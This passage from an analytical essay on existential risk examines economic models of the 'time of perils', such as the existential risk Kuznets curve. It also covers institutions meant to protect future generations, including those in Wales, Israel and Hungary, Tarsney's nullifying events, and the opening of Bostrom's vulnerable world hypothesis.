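So far nothing in the model gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. The second step supplies one by letting people trade consumption for safety. Let x be the share of possible consumption that they keep, so that actual consumption is C = Ax. The hazard rate is then

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β,

where δ̄ sets the overall scale, α measures how strongly technology raises risk, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the risk, and giving up half of consumption cuts it by three-quarters.

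The model requires β to be greater than α, so the hazard rate would fall if people kept their consumption fixed and put every gain from new technology into safety. If β were no greater than α, people could avoid catastrophe forever only by letting consumption shrink towards zero.

An imaginary planner chooses x at each date to maximise people's expected well-being. The planner may discount the future heavily and need not be a longtermist. An example shows why the planner sacrifices more as people get richer. Suppose C is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is barely worth living, and well-being is 1 − 1/C, so each extra unit of consumption adds less than the one before. The table shows what happens if people give up a tenth of their consumption, with α = 1, β = 2 and a risk of 0.1 percent per year at technology level 2.

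| | Technology level 2 | Technology level 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being without the sacrifice | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Well-being lost through the sacrifice | 0.056 | 0.0056 |
| Annual risk without the sacrifice | 0.1% | 1% |
| Annual risk removed | 0.019 points | 0.19 points |

The richer society loses a tenth as much well-being, removes ten times as much risk and protects lives that are nearly twice as good. The same sacrifice therefore does about 190 times as much good for each unit of well-being lost.

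While people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and risk rises with technology. Beyond some level of wealth, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. This rise and fall is called the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea in environmental economics that pollution first rises with income and then falls. Expected growth also lowers risk before it arrives, because the planner has more reason to protect a better future.

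According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the data seem consistent with societies putting safety further ahead of growth as they get richer. The environmental parallel is less reassuring about how quickly this happens. Thorstad notes that few people expect the similar shift towards protecting the environment to prevent serious harm from climate change, though it may prevent the most extreme warming.

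### How much safety the model delivers

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this path from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, with technology growing by 2 percent a year. They set the hazard rate in 2024 at about 0.1 percent per year, the Stern Review's figure, and chose other values that put the peak around 2049, so that date is an assumption rather than a forecast. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from 2024 onwards, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology in 2024 would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

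A total risk of 35 percent is far too high to count as existential security. Most of it comes from the slow decline after the peak, and roughly nine-tenths of the accumulated hazard comes after 2049. The decline is slow because, in the long run, technology has to grow 32-fold to halve the hazard rate, which takes about 170 years at 2 percent growth. The simulation's time of perils therefore lasts for centuries, while by Thorstad's calculations, near-term work has enormous value only if the danger is much briefer.

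Safety also becomes very expensive in the model. In the long run, the share of possible consumption that people keep halves about every 58 years, although consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year, or around a millionth of its output, specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the sacrifice, since regulations also reduce consumption and much other safety spending indirectly reduces existential risk. Even so, the model requires people to become willing to give up almost everything they could consume.

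Permanent survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption rises. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a number called γ, which must be above 1 for permanent survival to be possible. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value they get from another dollar. If γ is 1.5, as in the simulation, doubling consumption cuts that value by about 65 percent. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow for permanent survival. When γ is below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero.

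Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic estimates in support of a γ above 1. But those estimates come from choices people made at past and present incomes, and the survival result holds only if γ stays above 1 at incomes many thousands of times higher.

### When invention is the danger

Faster development shortens exposure to state risk, but it doesn't reduce step risk (which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk), because that risk comes from developing something new. Suppose scientists will carry out ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of destroying the world. The total risk is 9.6 percent whether they take ten years or a hundred, and they could lower it only by skipping some experiments. The economist Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model works this way. If all risk were of this kind, stopping technological development altogether would be safest.

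The speed of progress affects total risk if experiments become more or less dangerous when they happen together. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate varies with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. Faster progress adds risk if ζ is greater than 1, for instance because researchers have no time to learn from one result before producing the next, and reduces risk if ζ is less than 1.

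This balance shifts in favour of speed when a planner is already making sacrifices for safety, because some safety measures can cover several risky projects at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, can protect against two risky biology projects as well as against one, so running both at once halves how long people must pay for the monitoring. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, so running the projects together saves nothing on that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their model overstates this saving and that the overall effect of speed on step risk is ambiguous.

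The December 2025 version considers both kinds of risk together. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business publication, quotes that version's conclusion that if step risk rises more than in proportion to speed, the safest growth rate may be finite. That rate remains above zero as long as there is any state risk. For example, suppose a set of discoveries takes humanity through a range of technology with a state risk of 0.1 percent per year, and step risk per year rises with the square of the speed. Halving the time then doubles the total step risk.

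| Years taken | Accumulated hazard from state risk | From step risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 200 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.213 |

Taking 50 years is safest. Taking 100 years would leave a society both less safe and less prosperous, so it has no reason to go that slowly. A society that takes 25 years would be safer if it slowed down, but less prosperous.

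2PM concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes catastrophe more likely once danger exists. That follows only if the world is progressing more slowly than the safest speed, and the proof that the safest speed is above zero doesn't establish this. If most of today's risk comes from creating new technologies, as Ord's high estimate of the risk from AI suggests, the safest speed could well be slower than the present one.

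### When safety falls behind

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which acceleration makes survival impossible. Technology raises risk and safety measures lower it, but the measures improve on a fixed timetable regardless of how fast technology advances. The hazard rate is proportional to Ax, where A is the level of technology and x now stands for the state of the safety measures and falls with the square of time.

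Suppose the risk starts at 5 percent per century. If technology grows with the square root of time, safety measures outpace it and humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving for ever. If technology instead grows with time to the power of 1.5, the hazard rate still falls, but too slowly to give humanity any chance of surviving for ever. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is then about 40 percent, and its chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 20,000.

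The disagreement about growth is therefore partly about how safety measures develop. A faster economy produces wealth and laboratory tools sooner, but trust between governments and experience of which precautions work may take just as long to build however fast the economy grows. If safety comes mostly from wealth and tools, growth brings it sooner, but if it comes mostly from trust and experience, growth can create new risks before the safety measures are ready.

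People may also be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes a strategy of advancing technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. If vaccines had come before long sea voyages, for example, they could have prevented the pandemics that European ships brought to the Americas. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, people might have settled beyond Earth before they could fight a nuclear war.

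Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the order in which technologies are developed can matter more than the speed. They say that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Their case for growth applies to broad technological progress and does not support accelerating one dangerous technology on its own.

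### Would real governments do it?

Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, but he raised several objections to the 2020 version. In that version, the hazard rate was δ̄C^ε H^(−β), where C was the output of consumption goods and H the output of safety goods. People who expect high existential risk mostly fear engineered pathogens and AI, which become more dangerous as technology advances, whether or not consumption grows. Thorstad saw no reason to assume that results about consumption would carry over to these risks.

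The later versions largely answer this objection. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced safety goods with the share of output that people choose not to consume. In the 2024 version, technology also raises the hazard rate directly, and the curve still appears. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism.

Thorstad also objects that sacrifice can't always make us safer, and this objection still stands. More labour with present technology wouldn't stop a large asteroid, and the technology that could stop one brings its own risk. Aschenbrenner conceded a similar point in 2020, that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly. In the new model, the same issue is whether β is greater than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose both numbers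 for illustration, so the simulation isn't evidence about either.

Thorstad also doubts that governments would choose the best policy. Safety from extinction is a global public good that benefits every country, even those that don't help pay for it, so each government would prefer that others pay. Short election cycles also make it easy for governments to neglect the distant future.

To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose the world consists of twenty equal countries that decide separately. Each bears the whole burden of its own restraint but gets only a twentieth of the benefit. If the simulation's other values stay the same, sacrifices begin about 110 years later, the hazard rate peaks about nine times as high, and humanity's chance of survival falls from 65 percent to about 2 percent. The hazard rate still rises and then falls, so it can follow a Kuznets curve even when humanity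 will almost certainly destroy itself.

Faster growth would still improve the odds in this example, because even selfish countries would start paying for safety sooner, so neglect alone doesn't make faster growth harmful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a slowdown reduces risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the safety that growth would otherwise bring. They acknowledge that this can happen, as in their counterexample, and that Shulman and Thornley consider present policy far from optimal.

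Rivalry between countries could be such a failure. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft of the paper, a commenter argued that fear of conquest can drive governments to develop dangerous weapons no matter how rich their people are. Extra wealth makes restraint easier, but it also pays for more weapons. If governments care mainly about their strength relative to rivals, they have no reason to become more cautious as everyone gets richer.

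### Danger and impatience

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) suggests that a high risk of extinction may itself discourage prevention. It compares the chance that a person dies with the chance that everyone does, as reasons for caring less about the future. If an individual's yearly risk of death is m and the yearly risk of extinction is M, a selfish person multiplies the value of each further year by (1 − m)(1 − M), so the two risks count equally.

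Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves needn't discount future benefits for their own death, because their children can enjoy those benefits. If births exactly replace deaths, the multiplier becomes 1 − M. Having children doesn't protect against extinction, so someone who comes to believe extinction is more likely has a reason to become more impatient. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it, which makes extinction even more likely.

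Their analysis derives discount rates but doesn't model how much to spend on prevention. A higher extinction risk lowers the value of the future, but it can still justify spending more on prevention. Suppose people discount the future by 2 percent a year for reasons other than extinction risk. If the extinction risk is 0.1 percent per year, the future is worth about 48 years of present well-being, and if the risk is 2 percent per year, it is worth only 25. But a measure that cuts this year's risk by a tenth removes twenty times as much risk at the higher level, so it is worth about ten times as much overall.

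Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a measure would lower the risk, because they could then approve it and immediately lower their estimate of the risk. Anyone who proposes a preventive measure presumably believes this, so the exception covers many cases. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also weights each future year by the chance of reaching it, and the model still produces the Kuznets curve.

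The effect on today's decisions may be small too. Economists' models typically use a discount rate of around 5 percent a year, and accepting the Stern Review's figure would add only 0.1 percentage points. The paradox applies most strongly to slow measures in a very dangerous world. An institution might take 50 years to start reducing risk. Humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving that long if the annual risk is 0.1 percent, but only a 36 percent chance if it is 2 percent. People who think the danger is that high have good reason to prefer quick measures to lasting ones.

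### Could humanity run out of new dangers?

Ord offers a different reason to expect risk to fall. *What is existential security* quotes a passage of *The Precipice* in which he suggests that there may be only a limited number of new man-made risks. Humanity might reach a technological ceiling and stop introducing them. Later generations could then concentrate on known dangers instead of facing new ones every century.

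Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where an occasional black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it. If the number of balls is limited, the urn eventually runs out. Humanity would almost certainly not survive Sittler's 500 technologies, each with a 1 percent risk, but would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving 50. The chance would be higher if some technologies protected against others, as *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* suggests.

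That essay also assumes that a civilisation with fully developed technology would be stable, which needs a separate argument. Reaching a technological ceiling would end the step risk from new inventions but not the state risk from existing ones. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a ceiling is permanent stagnation, which is eventually fatal if any risk remains. If growth in their simulation stopped around the year 2950, the risk would stay at about 0.4 percent per century and humanity would last roughly 26,000 years on average. People in 2950 would already be consuming only about 1/55,000 of what they could. Ord's ceiling would therefore bring lasting safety only if the risk there were extremely low or people could keep lowering it without new technology.

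The number of distinct ways to cause an existential catastrophe could be small even if invention never stops. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of their parts, so nobody will ever build them all. But a new machine doesn't necessarily add a new ability, so the number of possible machines isn't the relevant measure of how many dangers there are.

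A long period of rapid invention without any new kind of existential danger would be evidence that the stock of such dangers is small, especially if defences against the old ones kept improving. A steady supply of new dangers from combinations of existing technologies would count against it. The evidence so far is thin because there has been no long period without a new danger. Nuclear weapons are only about eighty years old, and people identified engineered pandemics and misaligned AI as existential risks later still.

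Even a fixed stock could become more dangerous as the means of destruction spread. Sandberg observes that a given technological goal generally becomes easier to achieve over time, and more people become able to achieve it. Luckily, nuclear weapons require rare materials and expensive facilities. If household ingredients had been enough, civilisation could well have ended once many people knew how to make them.

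Skipping the most dangerous inventions would be difficult too. Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and have strong reasons to do so, and none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. Ord's own estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from unforeseen man-made dangers this century implies that he doesn't expect us to run out of dangerous inventions soon.

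## Can institutions founded now keep risk low for centuries?

If dangerous inventions keep coming, people will have to find and manage each new danger. Founding one institution that does this well could lower the hazard rate in many later centuries. This is the main argument for building humanity's capacity to handle danger instead of fixing dangers one at a time.

Suppose each of the next five centuries brings one new danger with a 10 percent chance of ending humanity. Humanity would have a 59 percent chance of surviving all five. Eliminating this century's danger would raise that to 66 percent. An institution that only halved each danger, but lasted all five centuries, would raise it to 77 percent. If the institution closed after two centuries, the chance would be about 66 percent, about the same as from eliminating this century's danger alone. The case for institutions therefore depends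 heavily on how long they last.

Ord's version of the argument is about humanity as a whole rather than any single institution. Thorstad reports that Ord treats humanity as a young collective agent that can acquire "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience, self-discipline and unity. A group can have traits that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not. For example, an impatient parliament might set up an independent office to watch for dangers that will arrive long after the next election.

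### Designs for a more patient government

The most detailed proposals come from John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021). They attribute political short-termism to officials knowing little about the distant future, caring less about it than about the present, and working under rules that reward quick results. Elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead.

One of their designs is a research institute inside government that sets its own agenda. It would publish regular reports on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Professional associations, rather than politicians, could choose the researchers, and the law could oblige the legislature to read the reports and respond. The institute would mainly address ignorance, though publicity would also make its warnings harder for politicians to ignore.

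Posterity impact statements would work like the environmental assessments that many governments already require. Anyone proposing a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to publish a forecast of those effects. Legislators who proposed a harmful bill might face only embarrassment, or they might have to pay an insurance premium against the expected damage. The premium would be hard to set for existential risk, because nobody could check whether a forecast of a one-in-10,000 danger was right.

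John and MacAskill also propose a permanent assembly of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who would advise on behalf of future people. Members would serve for about two years and never face an election. Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016, is a partial precedent. Its deliberations led to a referendum on removing the constitutional ban on abortion, so advice without legal force can still change policy.

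Their most ambitious design, which they call speculative, is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Its members would also be chosen at random, and no bill could become law without their consent. Decades later, their successors would set the former members' pensions according to how well those members' decisions had turned out. The successors would know that a later house would judge them in turn, including on how fairly they had set the pensions.

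The pension scheme suits slow, visible problems such as debt or soil loss better than existential risk. Members who tolerate a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction will almost certainly collect their full pensions, and if extinction does occur, nobody will be left to cut those pensions. The house would have to judge its predecessors on the risks they took as well as on what happened, which would require good risk estimates.

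### What happened to real bodies for future generations

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its head, Shlomo Shoham, could examine any bill and attach an opinion on its long-term effects. The commission could also initiate bills, according to a World Future Council paper (2016). According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), the commission's most significant power was probably its ability to delay bills, because Shoham was entitled to enough time to prepare an opinion. He rarely used this power, and only behind the scenes, since it risked antagonising everyone. The commission still lasted only one term, until 2006. Members of the Knesset objected to its cost and felt that it had too much authority to interfere in their work.

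Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in December 2007. The first, Sándor Fülöp, ran an independent office from 2008. In a reform that took effect in 2012, parliament merged the country's ombudsman offices and made the post a deputy's, according to the Hungarian ombudsman's office (AJBH, *The Role of the Ombudsman*). The post survived the reform, although John and MacAskill give the commissioner's dates as 2008 to 2012. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development notes that the deputy can still comment on draft laws, and that citizens' petitions can lead to a review by the Constitutional Court.

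John and MacAskill conclude from these two cases that bodies with a veto or similarly decisive powers are at present too partisan to survive a change of government, so they recommend starting with advisory bodies. But the Israeli commission's main power was only to delay, and a purely advisory body can fail too. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although the office had produced about 750 studies since 1972. In a 1990 survey, 91 percent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and according to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

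Wales has the best-known surviving body. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 now requires 55 public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. It also created the post of commissioner, with a seven-year term. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker has held it since. Minnis (2026) explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* that public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations. Walker, however, told a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament, that bodies have to respond to recommendations but need not carry them out.

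The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) reviewed the Act's first ten years and found pockets of good practice but no change across the whole system. The commissioner's strongest power is to formally review a public body, which Howe had done twice and Walker had not yet done. One witness pointed out that an office with £1.6 million a year was trying to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The Welsh Government was more positive, saying in a written Senedd answer, *WQ98173* (2026), that Howe's 2022 review had directly led to a significant internal reform.

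The clearest candidate for a large effect of the Act in Wales is the cancellation of a relief road for the M4 near Newport. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in June 2019, although the government had already spent more than £100 million on it and a public inquiry had supported it. Emily Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, reports that Walker partly credits the Act for the decision. But Drakeford's stated reason was irreversible damage to a nature reserve, and he might have made the same decision without the Act. Several witnesses told the Senedd committee that they could rarely show that the Act had caused a particular decision.

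The Welsh Conservatives (2026) promised in their manifesto to abolish the office of the Welsh future generations commissioner. Plaid Cymru formed the next government instead, and the commissioner was still active in November, when Walker began a review of the renewable energy transition. Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) indicates that this is the third formal review in the post's history.

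Wales's record provides little direct evidence about existential risk, because the commissioner works mainly on climate, health, culture, the economy and food. The office recently called for a pause on new AI data centres over their use of water and energy and their effects on local communities (Stephen Price, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*).

These four cases allow a crude estimate of how long such bodies last. The bodies operated independently for a combined total of about 42 years, during which legislators closed or demoted three of them. At that rate, about 7 percent a year, a new body would have an even chance of lasting ten years. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.5 to 20 percent. The sample is also skewed, since people discuss the Israeli and Hungarian bodies partly because they failed. Other institutions last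 far longer. The US Congress, which closed the Office of Technology Assessment, has met since 1789.

Most bodies set up to represent future generations have little legal protection or power. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) finds that most rely on advocacy, reports and bringing people together. It recommends clear but flexible mandates, legal protection and broad support across politics and civil society. Like arms treaties, these bodies last only as long as enough politicians want to keep them.

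### When later events undo the work

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney offers a way to calculate how much such fragility reduces an action's benefit. Tarsney considers an action that makes some good state of the world more likely, such as the survival of civilisation or a better constitution. The benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls an "exogenous nullifying event", after which the state of the world no longer depends on the action.

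An action that brings about a good state can lose its effect in two ways. Someone may undo that state, for instance by repealing a law. Or the state may have come about later without the action, for instance because someone else would have passed a similar law twenty years later, after which the first law makes no difference. If each kind of event has a half-percent chance of happening every year, the combined rate is about 1 percent a year.

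If nullifying events occur at a constant rate r, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). In the simpler of Tarsney's two models, humanity stays on Earth and the good state is worth a constant amount v each year. If the action raises the probability of the good state by p, its expected value is

p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt.

The integral adds up the benefit over time, weighting each year by the chance that the effect has survived until then. At a rate of 1 percent a year, that chance is e^(−1), or 37 percent, after 100 years, and e^(−5), or 0.7 percent, after 500 years. The first century contributes the equivalent of 63 years of full effect, and the first five centuries together contribute 99. Even if the institution could in principle last forever, its total expected benefit would equal 100 years of full effect.

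| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Chance the effect survives 100 years | Chance it survives 500 years | Total benefit over 500 years, in years of full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 90% | 61% | 393 |
| 1 percent | 37% | 0.7% | 99 |
| 7 percent | 0.1% | Practically none | 14 |

(Tarsney starts the clock 1,000 years from now, because people may be able to predict nearer events in more detail. The table starts it today.)

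The rate matters a great deal in Tarsney's own comparison of $1 million spent on reducing existential risk with $1 million spent on public health in poor countries. Tarsney counts only the benefits of risk reduction that come more than 1,000 years from now. If humanity stays on Earth and the rate is 1 percent a year, risk reduction does about a millionth as much good as public health. That result uses a deliberately tiny estimate of what $1 million can achieve. With more generous figures, risk reduction does more good than public health, but only if the rate is below about 0.6 percent a year.

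Tarsney thinks later events probably cancel the effects of institutional reforms at a higher rate than those of direct work on existential risk. Later generations can repeal a reform, or introduce it themselves if the present generation fails to. Extinction is much harder to reverse, so preventing it makes a more lasting difference.

Uncertainty about the rate weakens this conclusion. Suppose a new institution has a 90 percent chance of being fragile, with a rate of 7 percent a year, and a 10 percent chance of being durable, with a rate of 0.1 percent a year. Its effect has about a 9 percent chance of surviving one century and a 6 percent chance of surviving five centuries. Almost all of the long-term benefit comes from the durable kind. Founders who can't tell the two kinds apart in advance might therefore do best to try many designs and expect most to fail.

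Tarsney mentions constitutions strong enough to resist a temporary ruler but flexible enough to adapt, and values supported by a combination of ideas, traditions and institutions, as in long-lived religions. It is hard to know which combination will work. A body that is almost impossible to abolish, as a world government might be, would lower the rate but could also make its mistakes permanent.

### Wisdom, unity and patience

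Thorstad doubts that better institutions and growing wisdom could end the time of perils even if they lasted. Neither Sagan nor Ord explains in much detail what becoming wise involves, why it should happen soon, or how it would sharply reduce existential risk. Bostrom suggests that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds that hope reasonable but thinks these trends are too moderate to cut risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

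Thorstad argues that unity could raise any actor's stake in safety by at most about twentyfold. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the harm from a global catastrophe. If its country has 5 percent of the world's people, joining a united humanity would make it count twenty times as many. This limit assumes that many countries have at least 5 percent of the world's population, but only India and China do. The factor is about 24 for the United States and in the thousands for small countries. Twentyfold is still roughly right for the governments whose choices affect existential risk most.

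Thorstad considers a twentyfold gain far too small. Near-term work becomes enormously valuable when risk is down to 0.01 percent per century, and getting there from 20 percent would take a 2,000-fold reduction. But a larger stake can reduce risk more than proportionally. In the earlier example of twenty countries deciding separately, a twentyfold larger stake raised the chance of survival from 2 percent to 65 percent, though neither amounts to existential security.

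Thorstad accepts that commissioners and citizens' assemblies can make governments somewhat more patient, and says that many such changes have increased attention to climate risk. But existential security might require great sacrifices for the sake of people in the far future, and Thorstad expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are. In Israel, politicians rebelled before voters could, which partly fits this prediction.

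Thorstad can imagine an institution that lasts several centuries. But in the Ord–Adamczewski model, even five centuries of perfect protection are worth only five times the value of the present century, because risk then returns to its previous level.

Supporters of institutions can reply that protection needs to last only until risk has fallen for other reasons. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century during a dangerous period, and an institution halves the hazard rate for as long as it exists. The table compares an institution that lasts the whole period with one that has a 1 percent chance of closing permanently each year.

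| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of survival with no institution | With one that may close | With one that lasts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 71% | 80% |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 37% | 57% |

The fragile institution delivers about two-fifths of the possible gain if the danger lasts two centuries, but only about a sixth if it lasts five. It can also do permanent good even if it closes early. If it prevents human extinction in its fourth year and closes in its fifth, humanity is still alive. Tarsney's 1 percent rate would then apply to the institution's continuing protection, while the benefit of having prevented that extinction could last much longer.

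This reply depends on the time of perils hypothesis, or some other reason for risk to fall. If risk stays high forever, a temporary institution can do little more than delay catastrophe.

Another reply is that institutions can be replaced. Legislators may abolish a body and found a better one a generation later. Suppose the yearly chance of abolition is 1 percent and the yearly chance of a new founding, whenever no such body exists, is 4 percent. In the long run, a body exists about 80 percent of the time. This is much better than the steady decay in Tarsney's example, and a chain of successors could last far longer than any one organisation.

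But easy renewal makes founding the first body less important. Suppose that in any year without a body, there is a 4 percent chance that people will found one anyway. After a century, a body is then about 80 percent likely to exist, and founding one today changes that probability by less than one percentage point. In Tarsney's terms, the yearly rate of nullifying events is 5 percent, so founding a body now is worth 20 years of full effect. Renewal improves humanity's chances of survival, but today's founders deserve credit for it only if their work makes later foundings more likely. They might leave behind trained staff, a tested law or citizens who miss the body. Witnesses told the Senedd committee that the Welsh Act had influenced reformers abroad, which would count as this kind of effect if it led to durable bodies elsewhere.

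### The record of broad measures

Beckstead's case for broad measures rests on a longer history than any commission has. Past generations made their successors better able to solve problems mainly through general gains in education, knowledge, wealth and cooperation. If the future is as hard to foresee now as it was in Beckstead's example of a reader in 1500, general improvements may again do more good than plans for particular distant threats. This is also part of the appeal of Dickens's proposal for institutions that look after future generations.

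That record is impressive for health and prosperity, but nobody has measured its effect on existential risk, and the rough figures available look discouraging. If Ord's estimates are roughly right, the total risk is now more than a thousand times the natural risk, and it rose that far while education, science and wealth were making their greatest gains. The advances in physics and biology that improved people's lives also made nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens possible.

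Beckstead's defenders could answer that some broad measures, such as better judgement and cooperation between countries, may reduce risk even if faster science raises it, and that the world might be in more danger today without that judgement and cooperation. This is plausible, since most of the ways a nuclear war could start involve someone's bad decision. But the defenders could then no longer simply appeal to history, because the long record of progress combines all these changes and we can't tell from it which of them made humanity safer.

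Waiting for results won't settle the matter either. If a reform halved existential risk from 0.2 to 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 95 percent chance of surviving the next fifty years, compared with 90 percent without the reform. Survival is almost as likely either way, so it would provide hardly any evidence that the reform had worked.

Targeted measures face the same problem, but they usually have intermediate results that can be counted, such as asteroids found or warheads dismantled. Wales has 50 national indicators, but the Auditor General still told the Senedd committee that assessing the Act's value for money would be difficult, if not impossible. An unmeasured effect may still be large, and broad measures often justify their cost through ordinary benefits. But the case for using them to reduce existential risk rests mainly on judgement about how people make decisions in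 a crisis.

Some institutions can combine a broad purpose with results that people can check. For example, an agency that monitors wastewater for any new pathogen doesn't need to predict which one will appear, and researchers can measure how early the agency detects each winter's outbreaks.

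## Would strong global control bring safety, and at what price?

An agency that monitors wastewater can warn people about an outbreak but can't stop anyone from starting one. If a future invention lets a handful of people kill billions, a warning may come too late. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom concludes that general protection against such inventions would take far more surveillance of individuals and power over governments than any authority has today. Power on that scale could also ruin humanity's future.

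### A black ball in the urn

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful, or a mixed blessing), and humanity can't put them back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn still holds at least one black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck. Suppose anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have tried to keep the method secret, but other physicists would soon have found it. Governments could have banned glass and seized batteries, but plenty of both would have remained.

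The formal version of the hypothesis is conditional. If technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, even crimes that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
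- The world has no reliable way to make governments cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Survivors could probably rebuild after such an event, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low. Bostrom mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but sets the bar lower because even a smaller disaster could justify drastic measures. Anyone who wants strong control for the sake of existential security needs the stricter version.

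The paper distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people are enough | "Easy nukes", made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do enormous damage | "Safe first strike", where the nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation |
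| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing a little damage | "Worse global warming", where the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 °C |
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, and it has a hidden danger | "Surprising strangelets", where a physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter |

Some of these are imaginable because real events have come close to them. In the Cold War, missile submarines helped deter a first strike because neither side expected to find them all. A technology that tracked them easily would have removed that protection. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A similar mistake about whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere might have ended human history in 1945.

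The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still count as a black ball. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

### Why policing and world government

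Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, making preventive policing extremely effective, and establishing effective global governance.

Restricting all technology would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing, and Bostrom counts the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Selective restraint makes more sense. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bomb material easier to produce. But delaying a dangerous technology doesn't solve the problem if nobody finds a defence against it.

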